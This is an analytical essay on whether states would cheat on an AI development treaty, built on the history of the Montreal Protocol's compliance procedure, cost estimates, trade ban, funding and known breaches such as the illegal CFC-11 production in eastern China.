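# Incentives to cheat on an AI treaty compared with the ozone treaty

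## The ozone treaty, AI treaty proposals and the incentive to cheat

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty under which states agreed to stop making the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Every member of the United Nations has ratified it, and people who design international agreements often cite it as a model, lately for agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). They admire it partly because, when a state breaches the treaty, the other members look for the cause and help that state comply. But a breach of an AI agreement might decide which state dominates all the others, whereas a breach of the ozone rules puts some extra refrigerant on the market. This difference raises the question of whether members of an AI treaty could respond to breaches in the same cooperative way.

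### The Montreal Protocol and its non-compliance procedure

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the treaty's main target. Manufacturers put these compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon into refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, and used them to blow plastic foam and clean electronic parts. CFCs barely react with anything near the ground, so they drift intact into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. The chemists Frank Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed this mechanism in 1974, and in 1985 British scientists reported abnormally little ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the Protocol two years later.

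The ozone treaty limits the production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, where consumption means production plus imports minus exports. It first required partial cuts, which amendments turned into a full phase-out. Industrialised countries had to freeze CFCs at 1986 levels in 1989, cut them by 75% by 1994 and stop by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, with help from the Multilateral Fund. Members allowed a few exemptions, such as asthma inhalers, for uses that at first had no acceptable substitute. A substitute here means a product or activity that gives most of the benefit of the banned one without breaking the treaty.

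The United Nations Environment Programme's *Non-compliance procedure* (1998) sets out what happens when a state seems to have missed a limit. Any party with doubts about another's compliance can write to the treaty's Secretariat with evidence. The Secretariat sends the complaint to that state within two weeks, gives it at least three months to reply, and must pass the file to the Implementation Committee within six months of receiving the complaint. The Secretariat can also raise a case itself if it notices a possible breach while preparing its report to the members. It then asks the state for an explanation, and the case goes to the Committee if the state does not answer within three months or if diplomatic contacts fail to settle the matter.

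A state can also report itself if it has made its "best, bona fide efforts" and still cannot comply. Israel did so in 2025 after exceeding its 2024 limit for hydrochlorofluorocarbons, CFC replacements that the Protocol also phases out. UNEP's *list of implementation committee recommendations* records that Israel was already working on a plan to return to compliance.

The Committee consists of ten parties, which the full membership elects for two years, taking geographical balance into account. It normally meets twice a year. Its job is to establish the facts and the likely causes and to look for an "amicable solution". It exchanges information with the managers of the Multilateral Fund so that its findings can lead to money or equipment. The state under examination may join the discussion but may not help write the recommendations. The Committee can gather information on that state's territory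 only if the state invites it.

The final decision belongs to the Meeting of the Parties, the yearly assembly of all members. UNEP's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* gives the assembly a choice of:

- assistance, such as training, technology, money or help with collecting data;
- a formal caution;
- suspension of specific rights and privileges under the treaty, including those that concern trade, technology transfer and access to the financial mechanism.

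The ozone regime can therefore penalize a breach, but its procedure leans towards what lawyers call a facilitative procedure, which diagnoses the cause of a breach and helps the state return to compliance instead of punishing it. The legal study *new generation of environmental noncompliance procedures and the question of legitimacy* argues that newer procedures of this type owe their legitimacy to being facilitative and to ruling out any far-reaching suspension of a member's rights. If that is correct, a drafter can't simply copy the ozone procedure into an AI treaty and add heavy penalties, since states may accept the procedure partly because it lacks them.

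### What an AI agreement would restrict

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, offer a draft with concrete numbers. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and they want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, by which they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. (Other proposals, among them the AI Futures Project's Plan A of July 2026, also rest on a verified deal between those two countries.)

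Training a large AI model takes a huge number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, on specialised chips. The draft would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. This limit is low. By the draft's figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, and neither was unusual even in 2025. People could keep using existing models, but nobody would be allowed to train new ones above the limit.

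The coalition would also control computing capacity so that it could check compliance with the ceiling. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the AI computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen of those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so inspectors would have to look for fairly small clusters.

Counting chips isn't enough, though, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same amount of computation. So the draft also restricts some research, both work that advances frontier AI and work that would undermine the inspections. To check compliance with these restrictions, the coalition would have to rely on things like interviews and whistleblowers.

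The drafters worry about secret defection, in which a state stays in the treaty while covertly breaking it. They fear that AI systems will at some point become good enough to do AI research themselves. Scher and colleagues think the resulting feedback loop could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. A state that got there in secret, while its rivals kept to the ceiling, might then hold a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its preferred outcomes on all rivals and keep that position. A secret defection that goes far enough to change the balance of power before others respond is called a breakout. If this account is right, the contest is winner-take-all, with nearly all the gains going to the first state to arrive. None of these steps is certain, and the last seems the most speculative, but a government can fear this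 outcome without being sure it would happen.

A treaty can even make a secret project more attractive. In an open race, leads are short because every developer keeps advancing. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If a treaty stops the other developers, even a slow secret project keeps all of the lead it builds.

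Cheating might also be hard to detect. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out that a cheater could split a forbidden training run across many smaller sites of, for example, 5,000 chips each. They thought verification was probably feasible with enough political will, but judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of further development.

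As of early December 2026, no binding treaty limits frontier AI, and the existing commitments are voluntary or preliminary. Six technology chiefs signed a one-page pledge with President Trump in September (Silva, *Superintelligence Accord*, 2026). Trump and China's President Xi Jinping have an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). There are also plans for the two governments to share testing methods and warn each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Singapore has proposed a United Nations convention (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026), but Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that the United States opposes "any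 form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026).

### The cheating condition

A little algebra makes the comparison between ozone and AI more exact. Four quantities matter to a state that is thinking about cheating:

- C is its payoff from complying.
- T is its payoff from cheating undetected.
- K is its payoff from cheating when others catch it.
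- p is the detection probability, the chance that others find the cheating while they can still act on it.

If the state cheats, it gets K with probability p and T with probability 1 − p. It complies if complying is at least as good as that gamble on average:

C ≥ pK + (1 − p)T

Assume that getting caught is worse than getting away with it, so K is less than T. Then everything depends on where C lies. If T is no greater than C, the state has nothing to gain even from a perfect secret, and the treaty needs no detection at all. If T exceeds C and K is below C, rearranging the inequality gives the lowest detection probability that keeps the state honest:

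p ≥ (T − C)/(T − K)

And if K is above C, even certain detection fails, because the state does better by cheating and getting caught than by complying.

If C is 10, K is 0 and T is 12, a modest temptation, the required p is 2/12, or about 17%. If T rises to 100, the required p becomes 90/100, or 90%. As T grows without limit and C and K stay fixed, the required probability approaches certainty, which no inspectorate can promise.

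A facilitative procedure can either weaken or strengthen the incentive to comply. Using the same numbers, suppose members respond to a breach with help, so that a state they catch ends up with 8 instead of 0. With T at 12, the detection probability needed to deter cheating rises from 17% to 50%. But help can also make compliance less expensive, which raises C. If C rises from 10 to 12, a state gains nothing by cheating, for any value of K below 12. This is the best argument for the ozone approach, and it works when the gap between T and C is small enough for money and equipment to close. With T at 100, the help would have to be worth 90.

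Harsher punishment lowers the required p. With C still at 10 and T at 100, p falls from 90% to 45% if the other states can inflict enough damage to bring K down to −100. But they have to act within the response window, which is the time between the start of a breakout and the point at which a response comes too late. If they discover the cheating after that, the cheat still collects T. Under the ozone procedure, a complaint can take six months to reach a committee that meets twice a year, and that committee reports to an assembly that meets once a year, so a contested case could easily take a year to reach a decision. That delay is tolerable for refrigerants but looks much too slow if an AI feedback loop runs its course in months.

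C also depends on what a state thinks its rivals are doing. If one country secretly makes CFCs, a country that keeps to the rules suffers a little more ultraviolet light, like everyone else, but if one country secretly builds superintelligence, a country that keeps to the rules may end up at its mercy. Suspicion alone therefore lowers C and makes cheating look better, even to a government that would have preferred to comply. Good verification deters cheating and also reduces this suspicion among states that are complying.

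T also depends on what a government believes. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction at around 10%, and they think nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence. A government that fully shared their view would rate T below C, because it would expect a superintelligence to kill whoever built it, and it would comply without inspections. A government that expected to stay in control would rate T far above C. Much of the disagreement over whether an AI treaty could hold comes from different assumptions about which of these views governments would take.

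The condition does not cover unintentional breaches. A state may lack the customs officers to stop smuggling, or the records to locate all its chips. The ozone procedure suits such states very well, and an AI treaty would have some among its members. But it would be hard to tell them apart from states that only pretend not to know where their chips are.

The condition describes governments, and a firm has different incentives. A company that secretly makes CFCs wants profit and risks a fine or prison terms for its managers. Its government may gain nothing from the crime, and would then have good reason to accept foreign help in catching the culprit. With AI, the incentives of companies and governments may align. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments will play a major role in AI development and that the likely cheaters to plan for are well-resourced states, although they note that many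 of the same checks would work on companies. Recent politics gives that assumption some support. AsiaOne reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called the technological lead of American AI labs the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that sees a company's lead as part of national defence shares in the company's T, and may not search hard for a breach that benefits it.

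## Cost estimates: what states gave up by banning CFCs

How much a state could gain by cheating on the ozone treaty depends on what it gave up by complying. For the United States, the figures that people usually quote come from EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), which the US Environmental Protection Agency had to prepare to accompany its rules under the treaty. The agency compared several levels of control with a future in which nobody restricted CFCs at all. These are some of its results for the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars:

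| Policy | Benefits | Costs | Net benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating countries freeze CFCs at 1986 levels | 3,314 | 7 | 3,307 |
| Participating countries follow the Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| The United States follows the Protocol alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |

The Protocol in this table is the 1987 version, which required a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998 and a freeze on halons, chemicals used to fight fires.

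### Where the figures came from

Nearly all of the estimated benefit comes from preventing deaths from skin cancer. EPA assumed that without controls the world's CFC use would grow by about 4% a year until 2000 and by 2.5% a year from then until 2050. In its model, this destroyed half of the ozone layer by 2075, and the extra ultraviolet light killed about 3.7 million Americans born before that year. Under the Protocol, the number fell to about 90,000. The agency valued each avoided death at $3 million, let that value rise with incomes, and discounted future costs and benefits at 2% a year. Avoided deaths accounted for $3,440 billion of the $3,575 billion total benefit. The rest came from avoiding non-fatal skin cancers ($74 billion), cataracts ($3 billion), and damage to crops, fish, plastics and harbours ($58 billion).

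The modellers followed these people until 2165, by which time they assumed all would have died. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* gives larger totals for the same period, with over five million deaths and 25 million cataracts without controls. The difference seems to come from people born after 2075, whom the table leaves out.

EPA's estimates are open to doubt, but the benefits stay far above the costs under every change described here. The discount rate matters most, because the costs start at once and many of the deaths lie a century away. At 6% a year instead of 2%, the value of the avoided deaths falls from $3,440 billion to $54 billion and the costs fall to $5 billion, and EPA put the ratio at about 12 to 1. The model could not handle ozone losses above 50%, so the modellers capped them there. A cap of 30% would nearly halve the net benefit. The main estimate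 also ignores the possibility that people might spend less time in the sun as the ozone layer thinned. Sunstein points out that EPA may also have had an interest in making the treaty look good.

The final analysis came out almost a year after the United States signed the treaty, so it can't explain the decision to sign. But officials had an earlier estimate from Moore (1987), *Ozone Background Paper*, a memo for the White House Council of Economic Advisers. Moore put the benefits of a freeze followed by a 20% cut at $1,328 billion and the cost at no more than $13 billion. The ratio was about 100 to 1 even though he counted fewer than a million avoided deaths, against EPA's later 3.65 million. According to Sunstein, the Council's analysis settled a dispute between EPA, which wanted strict controls, and the White House budget office, which did not. DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental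 Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, also concludes that economic arguments played a significant role in the American decision to lead on ozone.

### What the United States would have gained by cheating

If the United States had secretly ignored the treaty while everyone else complied, it would have saved $21 billion. Assuming benefits add up, it would have lost the $1,373 billion in benefits from its own cuts and kept the $2,202 billion from other countries' cuts. In the cheating condition, the net benefit of complying (C) is therefore $3,554 billion and the benefit of cheating (T) is $2,202 billion. Since T is below C, the United States had nothing to gain by cheating.

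The first cuts are probably worth much more than the later ones, since the freeze alone delivers 93% of the Protocol's benefit. If other countries' cuts already protect most of the ozone layer, an American defection would cost Americans less than $1,373 billion.

It is hard to tell how much less, because EPA did not model that case. In the closest case it did model, it lowered the participation of other industrialised countries from 94% to 75% and that of developing countries from 65% to 40%, and the American benefit from avoided deaths fell by only $75 billion. An American defection might do more or less damage than that. If it did the same damage, the United States would lose $75 billion to save $21 billion, and T would be 3,500, which is still below C.

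So the American temptation to cheat was negative on any reasonable reading of these numbers.

### Why a small country's sum comes out differently

A country pays the whole cost of its own CFC cuts, but the ozone they save protects everyone. The United States was large enough that its own share of the benefit covered the cost, but most countries were too small for that.

A country with 1% of the American population and 1% of American CFC use, but otherwise identical to the United States, would pay 1% of $21 billion, or $210 million, for its cuts. Those cuts would protect 1% as much ozone as the American cuts, and the country would have 1% as many people to benefit. Its own benefit would therefore be 1% of 1% of $1,373 billion, or about $137 million. It would be $73 million better off if it cheated and nobody noticed.

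Complying is worth its cost to a country only if the country receives at least 21/1,373, or about 1.5%, of the benefit that the United States would receive from the same cut. A country that differed from the United States only in size would need at least 1.5% of the American population. In many developing countries the benefit per person would have been much lower, because darker skin protects against skin cancer and because economists put a lower value on a life where incomes are low. If the benefit per person were a tenth of the American figure, a country would need 15% of the American population to break even. That was around 36 million people in 1987, and most countries have fewer. If $1,373 billion overstates the value of a cut when others are already cutting, the threshold is higher still.

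Banning CFCs posed a standard free-rider problem. As Jehn describes it in a 2026 blog post, each country would like the others to save the ozone layer while it keeps making CFCs, and many economists before the Montreal Protocol doubted that countries could solve such a problem together.

Three developments changed the costs and benefits of joining the treaty for these countries. The firms that made CFCs began to sell substitutes, members banned trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and rich members paid developing countries' costs through the Multilateral Fund.

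### DuPont and the substitutes

The CFC ban hurt and benefited the same companies, whereas in most industries the losers and winners from a ban are different. The economist Scott Barrett makes this point about CFCs in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008). The chemical firms that made CFCs were also best placed to develop and manufacture the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed. DuPont, the leading American producer, had little left to protect by the late 1980s. Its CFCs had come off patent and no longer earned large profits, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

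American firms had another motive. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, by the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre (2000), explains that they expected strict rules at home whatever happened abroad and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same restrictions. They also needed the ban to sell their substitutes, because many cost five to ten times as much as CFCs and few customers would have paid that much voluntarily.

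But the same firms also had a reason to stall. A quota on CFCs makes the remaining CFCs scarce and expensive, and the extra money goes to whoever holds the quota. EPA estimated that American consumers would pay an extra $1.9 billion to $7.3 billion in this way by 2000, and that on pessimistic assumptions a two-year delay in substitutes would add more than $10 billion. It suggested a fee on CFCs to remove the incentive. The United States did introduce an excise tax in 1990, which started at $1.37 a pound for the standard compound, CFC-11, and reached $5.35 by 1995. By the middle of the decade many ozone-depleting chemicals cost American buyers three times what they would have cost without the tax. DeSombre notes that some observers give the tax more credit for the phase-out than the regulations themselves. (It also made smuggling profitable.)

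### Was the problem easy?

DeSombre disputes the common claim that the ozone treaty worked because substitutes already existed. DuPont had developed new propellants for spray cans in the 1970s, but it stopped looking for other CFC substitutes around 1980 and started again only in 1986, when negotiations for the Protocol were under way. That year the industry's lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, said that fully satisfactory alternatives would not appear "in the foreseeable future". DeSombre finds no sign that the companies were hiding substitutes they had already developed, and concludes that they really had stopped the research.

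Before the ozone treaty was signed, Stephen Andersen, who worked on ozone at EPA, organised an event in Montreal on alternatives to CFCs. The company representatives who came offered so little that he called it "almost a joke". He told Inside Climate News that after the signing, the companies looked at what they had and found much more than they expected. In 1988 AT&T and DuPont announced competitively priced CFC substitutes for electronics, food packaging and other uses.

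The refrigerant HFC-134a is probably the clearest example. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), who compared forecast and actual costs for 25 regulations, note that nobody could produce it commercially in 1986. From 1991, most new car air conditioners in the United States contained it.

Other writers put the events in the opposite order. Sunstein says that American industry began to shift its position in 1986, apparently because it had made progress on substitutes, and Jehn says that producers backed a phase-out only after they had found substitutes. DeSombre's dates make this order less convincing, because research on substitutes restarted only once regulation looked likely. But all of this happened within a year or two, and causation may well have run both ways.

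The Alliance complained in 1986 that every promising compound "identified" so far had some limitation, so chemists already had a list of candidate substitutes before the treaty. They lacked a reason to spend money on making them work. Some uses did not require a new compound. Many firms that cleaned parts with CFC-113 switched to other solvents or changed their processes to use less.

Barrett thinks protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight, but he calls the starting conditions unusually favourable. Both claims seem right. Governments in 1987 took a real risk by relying on products that did not exist yet, but they needed a better refrigerant, and chemists know how to look for one. Nobody knows of a comparable replacement for a decisive lead in AI, although some treaty designers hope shared access to AI could serve as one.

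### What the phase-out cost in the end

Sunstein says innovation made the treaty cost even less than expected, but whether that is true depends on which forecast he means. Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, compared two sets of American forecasts with later market prices. The forecasts from May 1986 were much too high for CFC-11 and CFC-12, the main compounds in foam and refrigeration, and slightly too low for CFC-113. The forecasts from August 1988, the date of EPA's final analysis, seem to have been too low. Harrington and colleagues, drawing on an earlier paper by Hammitt, judge the 1988 forecasts more accurate than those of 1986. So the phase-out was cheaper than people feared before the treaty, but probably somewhat more expensive than the $21 billion figure.

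The $21 billion figure was EPA's optimistic estimate, which assumed that industry would adopt new methods quickly. The agency's pessimistic estimate was $40 billion. Neither estimate includes temporary layoffs or the cost of administering the rules.

*The High Cost Of Cool*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, put the cost of the American phase-out at $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over ten years for refrigeration and air conditioning alone. This is much higher than EPA's estimate of $21 billion, but the two are not directly comparable because EPA's was for a 50% cut and the think tank's was for a complete phase-out by 1996. Car owners paid between $200 and $800 to convert an old air conditioner to a new refrigerant, according to DeSombre.

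Even if the think tank's upper figure were right, the American benefit from acting alone would still be almost 14 times the cost. It would matter more for smaller countries. The break-even share would rise from 1.5% to about 7%, so more of them would have had a reason to leave the work to others.

### Why the trade threat was credible

The Protocol bans trade between members and non-members in ozone-depleting chemicals and in products that contain them. A non-member could therefore sell refrigerators containing them only to other non-members, and that market shrank with each new member. Jehn notes that once the main producing countries had joined, non-members could barely buy the chemicals. India had planned to expand its CFC industry and at first refused to join. According to Inside Climate News, it agreed to join in 1992 as its potential market shrank and rich countries promised to help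 pay for the phase-out.

Threats to restrict trade often fail because nobody believes them. Sanctions usually hurt the country that imposes them as well as the target, and harsher sanctions give that country more reason to back down. Barrett argues that the ozone treaty escaped this problem because of leakage, the economists' term for production moving to countries outside a treaty. If members had stopped making CFCs but kept trading freely, they would have lost the business to those countries without saving the ozone layer. Cutting off trade would prevent this, so members had a selfish reason to carry out the threat. Other countries saw this and joined. Barrett reports that members never had to impose the restrictions.

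Members had planned to also ban goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any. They dropped the plan after experts judged it impracticable, and the narrower ban on goods containing CFCs was enough.

The trade ban's share of the credit is hard to determine because members never carried out the threat, which leaves only indirect evidence. In India's case, the money also arrived together with the pressure. The ban penalises countries that stay out of the treaty, which is a different problem from secret cheating. A member that cheats keeps its trading rights until the other members suspend them, as the non-compliance procedure allows.

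Even so, a fairly weak threat of suspension would have been enough to deter cheating. The small country in the example above gains $73 million if it cheats undetected. If getting caught would cost it $1 billion in lost trade, then by the formula for the cheating condition, a detection probability of 73/1,000, or about 7%, would deter it.

### The Multilateral Fund

The 1987 treaty took little account of the fact that some countries had more to lose than others. *Efficiency Issues and the Montreal Protocol on CFCs*, a critical chapter on the original text, lists this among the treaty's flaws. Developing countries could increase their CFC use, up to a limit, for ten years before they had to start cutting it. This delay postponed their costs but did not change the basic balance of costs and benefits for a country that expected little benefit.

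In 1990 members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' compliance costs. It started with $240 million, and by July 2007 contributions had reached $2.27 billion, according to Barrett. That is about a tenth of what EPA expected the United States to spend on its own cuts, even before adjusting for inflation.

For the small country in the example, the Fund would pay the $210 million and the country would keep its $137 million of benefit. It would then do better by complying than by cheating, even if cheating would never be detected, provided that it can't take the money and go on making CFCs. As DeSombre describes, the Fund spends much of its money on equipment, chemicals and expertise from firms in rich countries, which a government can't divert as easily as cash. These purchases also give industries in the donor countries a reason to support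 the payments. The 14-country committee that runs the Fund scrutinised spending plans, and at its third meeting it rejected every work programme in front of it as confusing and overlapping.

Rich countries could buy out the temptation to make CFCs for a sum that few of their taxpayers noticed.

### The comparison with Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set limits on greenhouse gases, suggests what happens when a treaty's expected costs and benefits look less favorable. The United States had pushed harder than any other country for the ozone treaty, but it refused to ratify Kyoto. Sunstein attributes the reversal to the costs and benefits Americans expected. The United States faced the most expensive cuts of any country, while prominent projections put the worst climate damage elsewhere, and some even had American farmers gaining from a warmer climate. Kyoto set no limits for developing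 countries. Before the negotiations ended, the Senate voted unanimously against any deal that would harm the American economy or exempt developing countries.

Several European governments made the opposite switch. Britain had resisted strict ozone controls partly to protect its own chemical company, Imperial Chemical Industries, but later became a leading supporter of limits on greenhouse gases. Such reversals make it hard to explain the difference between the two treaties by saying that some countries are more cooperative than others. Daniel Magraw, a critic of Sunstein, objects that the comparison plays down how different the two environmental problems are, and that governments may act on climate for reasons other than cost and benefit. His objection is a good reason not to read the estimates too literally, but high costs can still deter a government that has other motives.

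Barrett puts more weight on how the negotiators designed the treaties. Under Kyoto's compliance rules, a country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the country had to consent to its next limit, so it could demand one generous enough to cancel the penalty, or miss the target again. Canada ratified Kyoto, but its 2005 emissions were about 30% above its target.

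The two explanations fit together fairly well. Sunstein's numbers show why the United States wanted an ozone treaty, and Barrett's account shows why countries with much less to gain joined it and stayed. Kyoto had neither advantage. Its members could not easily have copied the ozone treaty's trade ban, because fossil fuels are used to make almost everything that countries trade, while CFCs were used in fairly few products.

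## The compliance record: who cheated on the ozone treaty and what followed

If the cost estimates are roughly right, few governments had much to gain by breaking the ozone treaty once the Multilateral Fund and the trade ban were in place. Most kept to it. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, compared countries' consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals with their limits. On average, countries stayed below the limits for most of the phase-out, and developing countries began to cut before their schedules required it. The main exceptions were rich countries, whose average consumption stayed above zero for the first few years after a complete ban. Lundberg and colleagues attribute this mostly to exemptions members had granted for uses without a good substitute.

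Individual breaches may not show up in averages, and official figures leave out production that a government conceals or doesn't know about. The cases below are more useful for judging how well the treaty works when someone cheats.

### Smuggled CFCs

Millions of cars and refrigerators in rich countries still ran on CFCs after the 1996 deadline, and developing countries could still legally make the chemicals. In the mid-1990s a smuggler could buy CFC-12, the usual refrigerant in car air conditioners, for a dollar or two a pound abroad and sell it in the United States for several times as much. Much of the difference came from the American excise tax of $5.35 a pound. Common estimates put the illegal trade into the United States at around 10,000 tonnes a year or more. The tax on 10,000 tonnes would have been almost $120 million.

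The smugglers mostly relied on false paperwork. The treaty allowed trade in recycled CFCs, which are chemically the same as new ones, so an importer could label a new batch as recycled. Other smugglers declared that a cargo was passing through Florida on its way to the Caribbean or Latin America, and then sold it in the United States.

American customs, tax and environmental officials began a joint investigation in Florida around 1994, with help from legitimate producers who had noticed that somebody was undercutting their prices. Some of the smugglers went to prison. In 1997, members of the treaty closed part of the loophole by agreeing to license all imports and exports of these chemicals, including recycled ones. A country that fails to set up a licensing system on time is now in breach of the treaty.

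The licensing rule came a few years after the first large shipments. Smuggling continued after that, particularly in Asia, but demand fell as old equipment wore out. No government needed to be punished, because the offenders were traders who were also cheating the US Treasury.

### Russia's missed deadline

In 1995 Russia told the other members that it could not stop making CFCs by 1996. Its economy had collapsed and its factories could not afford to convert, so it asked for several more years. The other members did not have to detect the breach, because Russia had announced it in advance.

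The Implementation Committee treated the announcement as a self-report under the non-compliance procedure. That December the Meeting of the Parties supported international funding for Russia's phase-out but made it conditional on better data and a detailed plan. It also barred Russia from exporting the chemicals, except to some of the former Soviet neighbours it already supplied. The meeting adopted the decision over Russia's objection.

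Russia counted as an industrialised country, so it could not draw on the Multilateral Fund. Most of the money came instead from the Global Environment Facility, a separate fund that rich governments finance. In 1998 the World Bank and a group of donor governments agreed to pay for closing the remaining Russian factories. The factories stopped production at the end of 2000, almost five years late.

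This case is the best evidence that the ozone procedure can use pressure as well as help. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, describes a threat to restrict Russia's trade that was "more implicit than explicit" but worked. That seems a little too strong, because the money arrived along with the restrictions and Russian industry was shrinking anyway, so it is hard to say which of these closed the factories. The restrictions did limit the damage in the meantime, but they didn't stop it completely, since smugglers sold some Russian CFCs in the West.

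Russia stood to save the cost of conversion and earn some export revenue by not complying. Donors could cover that amount, and they had several years to arrange the funding.

### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before they plant strawberries, tomatoes and other crops. It also destroys ozone. Lundberg and colleagues write that rich countries had to cut their use in steps, to 30% of the 1991 level by 2003 and to zero by 2005. Developing countries had until 2015.

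No single substitute for methyl bromide killed the same range of pests as cheaply. The treaty therefore let governments apply for exemptions for critical uses that had no technically and economically feasible alternative. The United States, with large strawberry and tomato growers in California and Florida, applied for far more than any other country. For 2005, the first year of the ban, members approved American use equal to about 37% of the 1991 level, more than the treaty had allowed in the two years before the ban.

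This was legal, and every application was public. A technical panel reviewed the requests each year, members argued about them, and the approved amounts fell until the last American exemptions for farming and food ended in 2016. Members had also chosen not to ban the fumigation of traded goods to keep pests from crossing borders, and this use continues.

When compliance became expensive for a powerful member, that member got the rule relaxed and had no need to break it. An exemption gives a state more reason to comply, because the state keeps the uses it values most. The other members could accept this because a few thousand extra tonnes of methyl bromide delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. The same concession would be much harder to make in an AI treaty. The use a government values most might be training a frontier model, and exempting that would defeat the purpose of the treaty.

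### The unreported CFC-11

The most serious known violation began around 2012, after the worldwide ban on making CFCs took effect. It involved CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam. The gas leaks out of old foam for decades, so scientists expected emissions to decline only gradually.

Scientists can estimate global emissions of CFC-11 from its concentration in clean air at remote stations. Sunlight in the stratosphere destroys roughly 2% of the CFC-11 in the atmosphere each year. Without new emissions, the concentration would fall at that rate, and the more slowly it falls, the higher emissions must be. An error in the assumed rate of destruction shifts the estimates for every year in the same direction, so a sudden change in emissions is easier to measure than the total.

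In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had fallen steadily from 2002 to 2012 and then only about half as fast. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, an increase of about 25%. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006, and old foam containing CFC-11 would not suddenly start to leak that much faster, so they suspected new production.

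Changes in the circulation of the stratosphere can also slow the decline. When the team included them in more detailed models, the estimated rise in emissions shrank by up to half but did not disappear. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by 50%, which pointed to a new source in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall together with other industrial pollutants, which suggested that the source was in eastern Asia.

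Within weeks, reporters and a campaign group, the Environmental Investigation Agency, contacted Chinese foam manufacturers. Several openly said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made good foam.

Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues then located much of the source in a May 2019 *Nature* study. They used frequent measurements from two stations downwind of China, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Concentrations there jump when the wind has crossed an emitting region, and researchers can use a weather model to trace where the air came from. The team found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more (plus or minus 3,000) in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

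This explained at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. Nobody could say with confidence where the rest came from, because much of the world has no station close enough to measure regional emissions.

China's government inspected more than a thousand firms, prosecuted some of them and set up new testing laboratories. It reported far less illegal production than the atmospheric measurements implied. The treaty's members called for investigation and better monitoring but did not formally find China in breach, although Lundberg and colleagues describe the production as a violation of China's commitments.

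Emissions fell quickly. In 2021, Sunyoung Park of Kyungpook National University in South Korea and colleagues reported that eastern China had emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, 10,000 tonnes a year less than in 2014–2017 and no more than before the violation began. In a companion study, Montzka and colleagues found that global emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to around 52,000.

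Some producers may have cut back before the first paper came out, so the publicity and the inspections may not account for all of the fall in CFC-11 emissions. Park and colleagues also tracked CFC-12, which factories often make alongside CFC-11, and carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for CFC-11. Emissions of both fell a year or two before those of CFC-11, which suggests that CFC-11 production was already declining in 2017 or 2018.

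Much of the illegal CFC-11 is still inside foam in buildings and will leak out over decades. Park and colleagues estimated the extra amount in eastern China at up to 112,000 tonnes. Montzka and colleagues estimated 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes worldwide, a range that is wide mainly because nobody knows how much the factories made. Both teams still expected only a limited effect on the ozone layer if production did not resume.

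Some other emissions remain unexplained. Luke Western of the University of Bristol and colleagues reported in 2023 that emissions of five less common CFCs rose between 2010 and 2020. Three probably escape during the manufacture of other chemicals, which the treaty allows. The other two had no known source. The quantities are small, and the increases are not clear evidence of cheating.

### Why slow detection was good enough

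The CFC-11 violation took about six years to detect and another year to locate. In that time it did little damage compared with earlier emissions. At the peak in the late 1980s, the world emitted around 350,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year. An extra 13,000 tonnes a year for six years comes to 78,000 tonnes, or less than three months of emissions at the peak rate. Even if all the gas in the new foam eventually leaks out, the total is at most a few years' worth.

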